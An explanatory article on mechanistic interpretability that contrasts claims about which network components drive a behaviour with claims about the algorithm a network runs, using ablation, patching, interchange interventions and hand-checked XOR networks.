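# Description modes in mechanistic interpretability: claims about components and claims about algorithms

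## Two questions about a network: which parts, and which procedure

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network and often change them. Training sets most of those numbers automatically, so the people who build a language model do not know beforehand how it will do a particular task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

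Mechanistic interpretability researchers make two main kinds of claim. A *component claim* is that a behaviour depends on certain named parts of a network. An *algorithm claim* is that the network carries out a particular procedure, with stated operations in a stated order. Researchers can easily slide from the first to the second. For example, someone finds ten parts whose removal ruins a model's performance on a task, then writes that those ten parts are how the model does the task. The kind of explanation a claim offers is its *description mode*, and an author who declares the mode tells readers what evidence to look for. In one scheme of seven modes, the formal name for the component claim is "implementational-topographic".

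### Marr's cash register

The distinction comes from the study of brains. The vision researcher David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level covers what the device does and why. The register adds because the rules people expect a bill to follow (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, a returned item cancels out) define addition. The middle level covers a way of writing numbers and an algorithm for combining them, such as decimal digits added from the right, with a carry whenever a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical machine.

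Knowing the algorithm does not tell you what kind of machine is running it, since a child adding on paper may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's transistors. Knowing the parts is not enough to identify the algorithm either, because there are usually several algorithms for one job, even with the number system fixed. Suppose a mechanic removes parts from a register one at a time and notes which removals make the total wrong. The list is correct and useful for repairs, but a list like that could come from a machine that adds column by column or from one that starts at the first number and counts upward.

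Marr described the levels as loosely coupled rather than independent. Connections are easier to add in brains than in conventional computers, for example, so some algorithms suit one better than the other. A list of parts can therefore rule out some procedures, but it rarely leaves only one.

The bottom level of a neural network, its implementation, is in one sense already known completely. Implementation here means the network's weights and activations, whatever chip they run on. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every output has a trivial explanation at this level, which is a list of every arithmetic step from input to answer. That list amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the answer it gives, but it is far too long to enlighten anyone. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*,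 similarly point out that at the middle level, without some interpretation of the activations, the only "algorithm" one can name is the forward pass, the entire run of the network from input to output. Both component claims and algorithm claims therefore simplify a calculation that is fully known, and the dispute is over which simplifications the evidence supports.

According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and explanations of them may cross it. That may well be right about finished explanations, but a researcher who has found a part still needs a further experiment to learn what procedure it belongs to.

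### What a transformer is made of

Most of the language models that researchers study this way are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. Each layer of the network then adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, layer $\ell$ does this:

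$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next.

The first term that the layer adds comes from its *attention heads*, which run side by side and move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues show that a head's work splits into two separable parts. The query-key part settles where information comes from: for each position $i$ it assigns every available position $j$ a weight $A_{ij}$, and the weights add up to one. The output-value part settles what moves. It is a fixed matrix, $W_O W_V$, that converts the vector at the source into the vector that the head adds at the destination. The head's whole contribution at position $i$ is

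$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. Two heads can have identical attention patterns and still do quite different things, because their output-value matrices differ. The outputs of the heads in a layer simply add up, so a researcher can delete one head and leave its neighbours as they were.

The second term comes from the *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's *neurons*, and there are typically four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead work with *features*, patterns of activation that each correspond to one concept.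 Heads, MLP layers, neurons and learned features all count as *components* if a researcher can intervene on them separately.

Because of the shared channel, a transformer's architecture does not show which components depend on which. The input to a head in layer 9 contains the output of every head in layer 2, whether or not that output affects the layer 9 head's computation.

### Finding the parts

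Researchers usually describe the parts behind a behaviour as a *circuit*, a subgraph of the network's computation with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. They find circuits mostly by disrupting parts of the network and seeing how the behaviour changes.

*Ablation*, the bluntest tool, replaces a component's activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. If the behaviour gets worse, the component was involved. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience. They write that ablation studies try to establish whether a network uses a concept, but "do not characterize how that concept is used". A researcher can also ablate everything except the circuit. The circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely it then reproduces the full model's behaviour.

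*Activation patching* is more targeted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients: a clean input on which the behaviour occurs, a corrupted input on which it does not, a site in the network, and a number that measures the behaviour. Take "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as the clean input, and the same sentence about the Colosseum as the corrupted one. The measure could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The researcher runs the corrupted sentence, overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run, and sees how far the measure moves back. A natural score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

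$$\frac{m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

A score of zero means the patch had no effect and one means it fully restored the behaviour, although a patch can also overshoot or move the behaviour in the wrong direction. A single high score is weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, patches of unrelated states do nothing, and the effect carries over to new examples.

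The parts a researcher finds depend on the choice of inputs and measure. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. A researcher using them to find where the model stores facts about animals would also find parts that merely favour common words. Adding the same prompts with "smaller" in place of "bigger" cancels out the preference for common words on average.

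Their own method, *path patching*, tests connections. Consider a tiny network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$. The input reaches the output by four routes, so one can write it as four separate copies:

$$f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

Replacing $x_3$ with a different input, while leaving the other three copies alone, tests whether the route through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ matters. The direct contribution of $f_0$ to the output stays the same, whereas ordinary patching of $f_0$ would change both routes at once. A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter, and its score depends on how little changes when all the other paths carry values from another input. These scores can be misleadingly high if a network is usually right and confident, because scrambling its input does so much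 damage that even a poor hypothesis appears to recover nearly everything.

Path patching supports a *wiring claim*, a claim about which components feed which others. Such a claim gives more information than a list of parts but less than a description of the procedure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this kind of work localization and say that "it does not consider what computations they perform".

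### Testing a procedure

An *interchange intervention* is physically the same operation as an activation patch, and in *Causal Abstraction* Geiger and colleagues propose using the two terms as synonyms. It is useful for testing claims about algorithms because the researcher also makes a matching swap, on paper, in a proposed algorithm. The researcher first writes down the algorithm with its intermediate values and specifies which activations stand for which value, a correspondence called the *alignment map*. The researcher then chooses two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the network on the base while overwriting the chosen activations with their values from the source. The researcher does the same to the matching intermediate value in the algorithm and checks whether the network produces the output the algorithm predicts, which *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods,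 calls the counterfactual label.

The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. An IIA of 100% over all the swaps the alignment map allows means the algorithm predicts the network's output under every one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) works through the reasoning with an addition algorithm. If swaps at some location always behave like swaps of the algorithm's intermediate value, the researcher has learned both what the location encodes and what role it plays in producing the answer.

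### Two networks that compute XOR

The difference between the two kinds of claim shows up in networks small enough to check by hand. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits $a$ and $b$ and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two networks that compute it, each with two hidden units that are either on (1) or off (0).

In Network 1, the first unit computes $a$ OR $b$ (it turns on when $a+b>0.5$) and the second computes $a$ AND $b$ (it turns on when $a+b>1.5$). The output is on when the first unit is on and the second is off. In Network 2, the first unit computes $a$ AND NOT $b$ (it turns on when $a-b>0.5$) and the second computes $b$ AND NOT $a$ (it turns on when $b-a>0.5$). The output is the OR of the two units.

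| Input (a, b) | Network 1, first unit | Network 1, second unit | Network 2, first unit | Network 2, second unit | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the first unit of Network 1, by setting it to zero, makes the output 0 on every input, which is correct for half of them. Ablating the second unit leaves OR, which is correct for three of the four inputs. In Network 2, ablating either unit makes the network wrong on one of the two inputs where the answer should be 1, so accuracy falls to 75%. The component claim "both units are needed for XOR" is therefore true of both networks.

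The ablation figures tell the two networks apart, 50% and 75% against 75% and 75%, but they are a bad guide to the procedure. We can rebuild Network 1 so that its second unit is on when $a$ AND $b$ is false, and the output is 1 when both units are on. The network still works out the same two facts and combines them in the same way, but it stores one of them inverted. Yet zeroing either unit now leaves 50%. The second unit's figure fell from 75% because a zero there used to mean that $a$ AND $b$ is false, and now means that it is true.

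Now the swap. Give each network the input (0, 0), and overwrite the first unit with the value it has on input (1, 1). In Network 1 that value is 1. The second unit is still 0, so the output becomes 1. In Network 2 the first unit is 0 on (1, 1), just as it was on (0, 0), so nothing changes and the output stays 0. (The rebuilt version of Network 1 outputs 1, like the original.)

The swap distinguishes procedures that fit the same component claim, and it also scores how well a network matches a proposed algorithm. If the proposed algorithm is "OR, AND, then first and not second" and its OR value is matched to the first unit, Network 1 agrees with the algorithm on all 16 pairs of base and source. Network 2 agrees on 10, an IIA of 62.5%, and in 4 of those 10 the base and source are the same input, so the swap does nothing.

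No alignment map can make the algorithm fit Network 2. Both hidden units are off for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), but $a$ OR $b$ is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second, so its value can't be recovered from the hidden layer. Trained XOR networks are less tidy than these two and can admit many more interpretations.

In other cases the alignment map is wrong. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) build a two-unit network that computes AND perfectly, and ask whether its two units stand for the two inputs. On input (0, 1) the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. The network adds them, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. Here the result is −1.2, so it correctly answers "false". If the first unit stands for the first input, replacing its value with the 0.60 it holds on input (1, 1) should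 change the answer to "true". The result is −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The swap fails because the network's first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. When the researchers rotate the activations back before swapping, every swap comes out as predicted. The network was following the procedure, but with each input's value spread across both units. A failed swap is therefore evidence against an algorithm and an alignment map taken together, and the map may be the part that is wrong.

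Successful swaps also need careful interpretation. The same paper reports alignments with 100% IIA on two tasks. In one, a network judges whether two pairs of items have the same relation, equal or unequal, and the network did represent "these two are equal" as a separate value. In the other, a language model judges whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The activations that appeared to represent "this word implies that one" actually contained the identities of the two words. Swapping both identities at once has the same effect as swapping the relation between the words, so a perfect score is consistent with either. Geiger and colleagues discovered this only by testing whether the supposed relation could be broken into smaller parts.

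### What the two claims assert

A component claim says: on these inputs, changing the activations of these components changes this behaviour. Ablation and patching test it directly.

An algorithm claim specifies the procedure a network carries out on certain inputs, including the operations, their order, and the activations that hold the intermediate values passed from one step to the next. Wiring claims and *function claims* fall between component claims and algorithm claims. A function claim describes what a single component does to its input. For a network with two hidden units, stating each unit's function and how the output combines them already gives the algorithm, but nobody obtains the algorithm this way for a language model with thousands of heads and far more neurons.

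High activation establishes neither claim. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly warn against concluding that a network uses some information just because we can decode it from the network's activations. They suggest that if someone threw wooden letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, though the pond makes no use of it. Strong activity is even weaker evidence of use. The AND unit in Network 1 is off for three of the four inputs, yet the network fails without it. If we added a third hidden unit that was on for every input but had an outgoing weight of zero, it would be the most active unit in the network, and no intervention on it would change any output.

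## What each kind of claim has to show

The name "implementational-topographic" comes from a seven-mode scheme on Mechanistic Validity, a website with criteria for judging claims about circuits. Its main pages date from May 2026 and list no author. The site is not a research paper and introduces no new measurement methods, so its criteria are only as good as the reasons behind them.

According to Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, the slide from describing components to describing an algorithm often starts with a name. After a patching experiment picks out certain heads, researchers name them for what they appear to do ("name-mover heads") and soon write that the model "computes" the whole task through them.

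Under the scheme, a researcher chooses one of seven modes before running the experiment. The table gives an invented example of each, for a language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Head A and MLP layer B are imaginary.

| Mode | What the claim states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementational-topographic (component claim) | Which components are involved | Head A and layer B affect the choice of verb |
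| Implementational-connectomic (wiring claim) | Which components feed which | A's output feeds B |
| Implementational, activation-statistical | What the activations look like | One neuron in B is active on 12% of words |
| Implementational-functional (function claim) | What one component does to its input | A copies the subject's number to the verb's position |
| Representational | What information the network encodes, where and in what form | One direction at the verb's position separates plural from singular |
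| Algorithmic (algorithm claim) | The procedure, step by step | Find the subject, copy its number, favour verbs that match |
| Computational | What problem the network solves and why that is the right one | Verbs agree with subjects in English, and number is what decides the form |

### Component claims

Mechanistic Validity's *Implementational Mode* sets four requirements for a component claim. Ablating each named component must make the behaviour worse under at least two ablation methods, such as zero and mean. The same ablations applied to neighbouring components, such as other heads in the same layer, must have little effect. The researcher must report the damage relative to a stated baseline. The researcher must also name the search procedure that found the components, because different procedures can return different sets for the same behaviour.

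In symbols, let $m(M)$ be the average score of model $M$ on the task, and let $M_{-c}^{a}$ be the same model after ablating component $c$ by method $a$. The damage is

$$\Delta_a(c) = m(M) - m(M_{-c}^{a})$$

A claim about a set of components $C$ then says that, for some threshold $\tau$ and a much smaller threshold $\delta$,

$$\Delta_a(c) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } c \in C \text{ and at least two methods } a$$

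$$|\Delta_a(n)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every neighbour } n \notin C$$

Nothing in these formulas mentions what a component does or what it feeds.

Two methods are required because zero can be an unusual value for the rest of the network to receive. Suppose the output of Network 1 from the XOR example turns on when the OR unit minus the AND unit exceeds 0.5. Setting the OR unit to zero cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. Setting it to its average value, 0.75, cuts accuracy only to 75%, and giving it the value it has on a randomly chosen input leaves about 69% on average. The OR unit matters by all three methods, but how far accuracy falls depends heavily on the replacement value.

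These criteria can miss a component that matters. Suppose we add an exact copy of the OR unit, and the output now turns on when either copy is on and the AND unit is off. Ablating one copy changes nothing, because the other still works, so neither copy qualifies. Ablating both cuts accuracy to 50%. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from experiments on language models, where later parts of the model partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input.

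Ablation can also overstate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues describe a song region in the zebra finch brain. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing immediately, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. An ablation result therefore reflects both the component and how the rest of the system reacts to losing it. Ablating groups of components as well as single ones would detect the duplicated OR unit, but the four requirements do not include group ablation.

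### Algorithm claims

An algorithm claim has to meet harder requirements, which Mechanistic Validity's *Algorithmic Mode* sets out. The researcher has to state what operation each step performs and what it reads and writes, precisely enough for someone else to program it. Path patching has to show that information travels from the components behind each step to the components behind the next. The steps also have to run in the claimed order, so corrupting one step's output at the right position should harm the step that reads it, while corrupting other positions should not. Finally, the procedure has to reproduce the behaviour with everything outside the circuit ablated.

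We can write a procedure as a chain of operations $f_1, \dots, f_k$, where each $v_i$ is an intermediate value (or several values held at once):

$$v_0 = x, \qquad v_i = f_i(v_{i-1}), \qquad v_k = \text{output}$$

Let $c_i$ be the components that carry out $f_i$, and let $P(c_i \to c_{i+1})$ be the damage from corrupting only the signal between two successive steps. Let $M_C$ be the network with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated. The claim says that

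$$P(c_i \to c_{i+1}) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } i$$

$$M(x) = M_C(x) = f_k(\cdots f_1(x)) \quad \text{for nearly all inputs } x$$

A list of heads in layer order does not meet these requirements, even if it begins "first these heads fire, then those". Every transformer runs its layers in sequence, so this order is a fact about the architecture.

### From parts to procedure

Suppose ablation has shown that head A and layer B both affect the choice between "are" and "is". Identifying the procedure the model uses to make that choice takes several more experiments, each of which can fail on its own.

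To test a wiring claim, the researcher uses path patching, replacing only the signal from A to B with its value from a sentence with a singular subject, "The key to the cabinet", and leaving A's other effects alone. If this reduces the preference for "are" much more than patching other paths of the same length does, then the connection from A to B matters, but the signal could still carry almost any information that differs between the two sentences.

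A function claim has to predict what a component will do on new inputs. If head A copies the subject's number to the verb's position, we can say what its output should be for "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" and compare that with its actual output. We can also replace the head with the claimed function and check whether the model still picks the right verb.

A representational claim has to say what information is encoded and in what form. In the simplest case, the claim is that some direction in the space of activations separates plural subjects from singular ones. Mechanistic Validity measures the separation as

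$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{plural}} - \mu_{\text{singular}}}{\sigma}$$

where the $\mu$s are the average positions of plural and singular sentences along that direction and $\sigma$ is their pooled standard deviation. A large $d'$ shows that a researcher can read the number off the activations. To show that the model uses it, the researcher has to move the activation along that direction and see "are" turn into "is".

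An algorithm claim then has to put the pieces together. The number has to start at the subject, reach the verb's position through A, and affect the verb through B, and these steps alone have to reproduce the model's choices. (To reach the computational mode, the researcher would also have to explain why this is the right problem to solve, and show that the model's errors fall where the problem itself is unclear.)

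Hu and colleagues instead distinguish *causal relevance* (changing a component changes the behaviour), *causal role* (what operation the component performs) and *organization* (how the roles depend on one another). In their example of organization, a mouse plans a movement, and activity in both hemispheres of a region at the front of its motor cortex predicts what it will do. Silencing one hemisphere disrupts this activity, but it soon recovers. When researchers silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The comparison shows that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and that one can restore the other, which silencing only one could not have shown.

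Hu and colleagues ask about representation (whether the network holds and uses some information) before function (what role a component plays), while Mechanistic Validity puts function first. The researcher in the verb example could do those two experiments in either order, which suggests that they are separate tests rather than successive steps.

### A wrong algorithm that passes

Network 2 in the XOR example computes "$a$ and not $b$" in one hidden unit and "$b$ and not $a$" in the other. Suppose a researcher wrongly claims that the units compute OR and AND and that the output is "OR and not AND". The claim states an operation for every step. Path patching confirms that both units receive the inputs and affect the output, in the claimed order. The circuit is the whole network, so it reproduces XOR perfectly, and the claimed procedure also gives XOR when we work it out on paper. If stating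 an operation is enough, the wrong algorithm passes every test in *Algorithmic Mode*.

A circuit can pass the sufficiency test even when the researcher has misunderstood it, because ablating everything outside the circuit leaves the network's own weights running inside it. Catching the mistake requires comparing the stated operations with what the units do. For example, the supposed OR unit is off on the input (0, 1), where OR gives 1. Mechanistic Validity requires a comparison like this for function claims, so the framework still holds if an algorithm claim must also meet the requirements of the lower modes. But *Algorithmic Mode* should have listed the comparison among its own requirements.

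Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* page sets a stricter standard. It requires interchange interventions with a stated causal model, meaning a written-out algorithm whose intermediate values the researcher can swap. The false description of Network 2 scores 62.5% on that test and would fail. The site's own example of a good algorithm claim, a three-step copying procedure in language models, would also fail, because *Algorithmic Mode* lists only measurements on the weights, patching and an isolated circuit as evidence for it, with no interchange interventions. Under the stricter standard, an algorithmic story without them is "an interpretation pasted onto implementational evidence".

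Neither page explains how to reconcile the two rules, but Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* suggests a way: "Instruments do not have description levels". That seems right, since an activation patch tests an algorithm only when the researcher has written down what the algorithm predicts. So the stricter rule makes more sense if it requires a stated algorithm that predicts the results of interventions, whatever tool the researcher uses.

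An interchange intervention tests what the network does with a value after it reaches some location, but not how the network produced that value, unless the algorithm also includes earlier values and the researcher swaps those too. The result also depends on the alignment map, and a flexible enough map can score well even on an untrained network.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, check the intermediate steps directly. They cut the network into stages $t_1, \dots, t_k$ and the proposed program into matching stages $h_1, \dots, h_k$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after stage $i$ into the program's values, and a function $\gamma_i$ translates back. Writing $t_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ stages run in order, their first axiom is

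$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first axiom requires that when the network and the program start from the same input, their intermediate values nearly always agree at every stage. The second tests each stage separately by giving the program's stage the values that the network had just before it. The other two replace part of the network, either everything up to some stage or one stage alone, with the corresponding part of the program and require the final output to stay the same.

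The false account of Network 2 fails the first axiom. The network's hidden units have the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but OR and AND each give different values for those two inputs. The intermediate values therefore agree on at most three of the four inputs, although the final outputs agree on all four.

Checking stages one at a time is not enough, because small errors can add up. If each of 20 stages may be wrong on 5% of inputs, the program could, in the worst case, go wrong somewhere on every input. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require testing the stages together as well as individually. They estimate the error rates by counting failures on a test set, which takes little compute. They also criticise interchange intervention accuracy for comparing outputs without directly comparing intermediate steps. That criticism is fair, but $\alpha$ has much the same weakness as an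 alignment map. The four axioms don't limit how complicated $\alpha$ can be, and a complicated $\alpha$ could do part of the computing that the researcher credits to the network.

### Does an algorithm claim include a component claim?

Mechanistic Validity puts six of its seven modes in a line, leaving out activation statistics:

$$\text{computational} > \text{algorithmic} > \text{representational} > \text{functional} > \text{connectomic} > \text{topographic}$$

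The sign > means "makes strictly more commitments about the target system than". If algorithm claims > component claims, anyone who establishes an algorithm claim has also established a component claim.

It is correct under the definition in *Algorithmic Mode*, which ties every step to a named head or MLP layer. But a researcher can also claim that a network follows a procedure $p$ without giving a settled list of parts:

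$$\text{there is an alignment map } \pi \text{ such that } \mathrm{IIA}(p, \pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

An algorithm claim of this kind implies that some components are involved, but not which ones. To test it by swapping values, the researcher has to choose a location, but this can be a direction in the residual stream at one word, where the value is the sum of what every earlier layer has added. A high score on the test can therefore support the claimed procedure without showing which heads and MLP layers wrote the value. The claim describes the steps in more detail than a component claim does, but gives less detail about the parts that carry them out.

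Evidence for an algorithm claim does not necessarily include the evidence needed for a component claim, even when the algorithm claim names its components. Suppose an attention head carries out a step in every ordinary run, but a backup head takes over whenever researchers ablate the first. The first head then fails the necessity test for a component claim, although the algorithm claim describes every ordinary run correctly.

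Comparisons between models make the ranking harder to defend. Hu and colleagues cite work in which circuit-level algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing them changed. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* calls for evidence about a mechanism from a second family of models, but allows the function to be the same "through possibly different components". In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study how to decide whether two models share an interpretation. That question would make little sense if an interpretation always included a list of one model's components.

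The framework also overstates how separate the modes are. Under it, evidence at one mode "does not constitute evidence" at a higher one without some bridging evidence. But ablation results can count against a proposed algorithm. If the algorithm needs two layers of attention and ablation shows that only heads in one layer matter, the model does not use that algorithm. Ablation rarely shows which of the remaining algorithms is correct, though.

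The *MIB* benchmark scores the two kinds of work on separate tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method must find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The benchmark builds circuits of several sizes from the method's ranking, ablates everything outside each circuit, measures how faithful the circuit is, and combines the results across sizes. In the causal-variable localization track, the benchmark supplies an algorithm with intermediate values, such as whether the ones column carries in two-digit addition. The method must find features of a hidden vector that stand for a given value, and it is scored by interchange intervention accuracy.

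On the circuit track, the methods that did best estimate each part's contribution or learn which parts to keep. On the variable track, a supervised search for directions did best, while features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into many rarely active features) did no better than plain neurons. A good score on one track therefore can't substitute for a score on the other. Neither track requires a method to discover an algorithm, because the circuit track does not need one and the variable track provides it.

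### Wording, evidence and rival explanations

*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* calls the step from "this head is in the circuit" to "this head is a name-mover" the field's most common silent overclaim, but gives no count. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to it. They used the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (would B have been different in this case if A had been?). For 186 claims from 50 papers, they compared the rung of the method with the rung that the wording suggested. The wording was on a higher rung for 53.5% of the claims they could score, and the average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at 64%.

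These figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations with human oversight. When Joshi and colleagues ran the same model again with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in only 41.9% of claims. Seven models also rated how strong the wording was, and their agreement fell short of the level the researchers had set in advance. The figures also depend a lot on how one reads ordinary words. The study's codebook treats "encodes" as a claim on the top rung, while the checklist at the end of the paper puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. The codebook puts interchange interventions on the middle rung, and the checklist puts them on the top. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could interpret a sentence, not whether the finding behind it is sound.

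The ladder does not line up with the difference between claims about components and claims about algorithms. Ablating a unit and swapping its value are both interventions, yet in the XOR networks only the swap distinguished the algorithms. The ladder does reveal an ambiguity in the word "necessary". Mechanistic Validity accepts ablation as evidence of necessity, while the codebook lists that inference as an overstatement. Ablation can show that performance drops on average without a component, but not that nothing else could have done the job.

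Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence of the right kind can still fit several explanations. This is another gap, and it matters more for algorithm claims. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour is sufficient for it, but other circuits may be too, so calling it *the* circuit requires ruling them out.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the same point in the language of econometrics: "Validation is not identification." A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures what happened under some test. Identification is the argument that the result singles out one explanation, and it rests on assumptions. A researcher who patches activations and then claims to have found the mechanism assumes that the patch did not activate a dormant parallel pathway and that the named components cover every route that matters. A researcher who searches for an alignment map and reports a high IIA assumes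 that the search found a real correspondence and not one that happens to score well. Lin and Liu want authors to list such assumptions, test at least one, and say what would change if the assumptions failed. This is reasonable, but a modest component claim needs fewer assumptions than they list. For example, "Ablating these heads lowers accuracy on these prompts" does not depend on having found every route.

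An audit of ten well-known papers found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three more partly did so. The other two kept them separate, and both were written to criticise existing methods. The researchers picked the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole. A larger audit found no such section in 30 further records, but its two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. It counted 19 or 26 papers that substitute validation for identification, depending on how it settled disagreements between the coders.

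*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes automating some of this checking by having a language model read a written explanation and look for evidence on each item of a checklist for minimal circuits. Such a tool can detect a missing test, but ruling out rival circuits takes more experiments, and the number needed grows quickly. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) explains that one example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size suffices, but a researcher has to rule out every smaller circuit to show that none of them does. GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and there are about 57 trillion ways to choose nine of them.

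*Interpretive Validity* nevertheless asks researchers to report how many circuits do nearly as well as the one they found. If $F$ is faithfulness and $C^*$ is the discovered circuit, the number it wants is the size of the set

$$\{\, C : F(C) \ge F(C^*) - \epsilon \,\}$$

If the set has more than one member, the evidence does not identify a unique circuit. In a language model, researchers can only sample from this set, but in a network with a few neurons, a computer can check every candidate.

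## XOR networks small enough to list every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks a few neurons wide on logic gates such as XOR, then checked every candidate explanation to see whether only one passes the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability. They call this uniqueness *identifiability*, a term from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the kind available would settle its value. If you are told only the sum of two numbers, for example, you can't work out either number, however many times you hear the sum. Similarly, a researcher could run every accepted test on a network without error and still have several explanations left.

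Two input bits allow only four inputs, and a computer can run each candidate on all of them, so the results don't depend on a sample of prompts.

### Two orders of search

Méloux and colleagues describe two orders in which researchers look for explanations. In *where-then-what*, a researcher first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what its neurons compute. In *what-then-where*, the researcher first writes down an algorithm, then looks for activations that could hold its intermediate values. Most circuit research on language models follows the first order, while interchange interventions belong to the second. Each order has two steps, so there are four searches in all.

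The circuit search goes through subgraphs of the network and keeps those with zero *circuit error*, meaning that each one, on its own, gives the same answer as the full network on every input.

The interpretation search assigns every neuron in each of these circuits a logic gate and a rule for which activations count as 0 and which as 1. This mapping is *consistent* if, on every input, each neuron's activation counts as the value its gate outputs. For example, if a neuron's gate is AND and the neurons feeding it stand for 1 and 0, its activation has to count as 0.

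The algorithm search starts from Boolean formulas that compute XOR, such as "($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$)". For each formula, it tries different alignment maps, which assign neurons to each intermediate value, and scores each map by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over all 16 pairs of base and source. A formula passes if some map gives it an IIA of 1. The mapping search then lists all the *minimal* maps that achieve this, meaning those from which no neuron can be removed while keeping IIA at 1.

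Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their main XOR network, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. That makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation for a function with only four possible inputs. When they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matches in the network, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings.

They also work through a second XOR network, which has 59 perfect circuits, and list 24 readings for one of them. They tried 56 formulas as candidate algorithms for this network, and 4 fitted. Interchange interventions ruled out the other 52, which also compute XOR correctly and so could not have been ruled out from the network's outputs alone. The test is demanding, but it did not identify a single algorithm for this network.

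### Why one circuit has so many readings

A small circuit can have hundreds of readings, in part because even a single neuron can be ambiguous. For example, a neuron whose activation is $a + b$ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as 1, but an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. The rest of the circuit may or may not rule out one of these labels.

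Ambiguity also arises because some combinations of values never occur. We can describe the output of Network 1 as "OR and not AND" or as the XOR of its OR neuron and its AND neuron. These descriptions differ only when the OR neuron is off and the AND neuron is on, and no input produces that combination.

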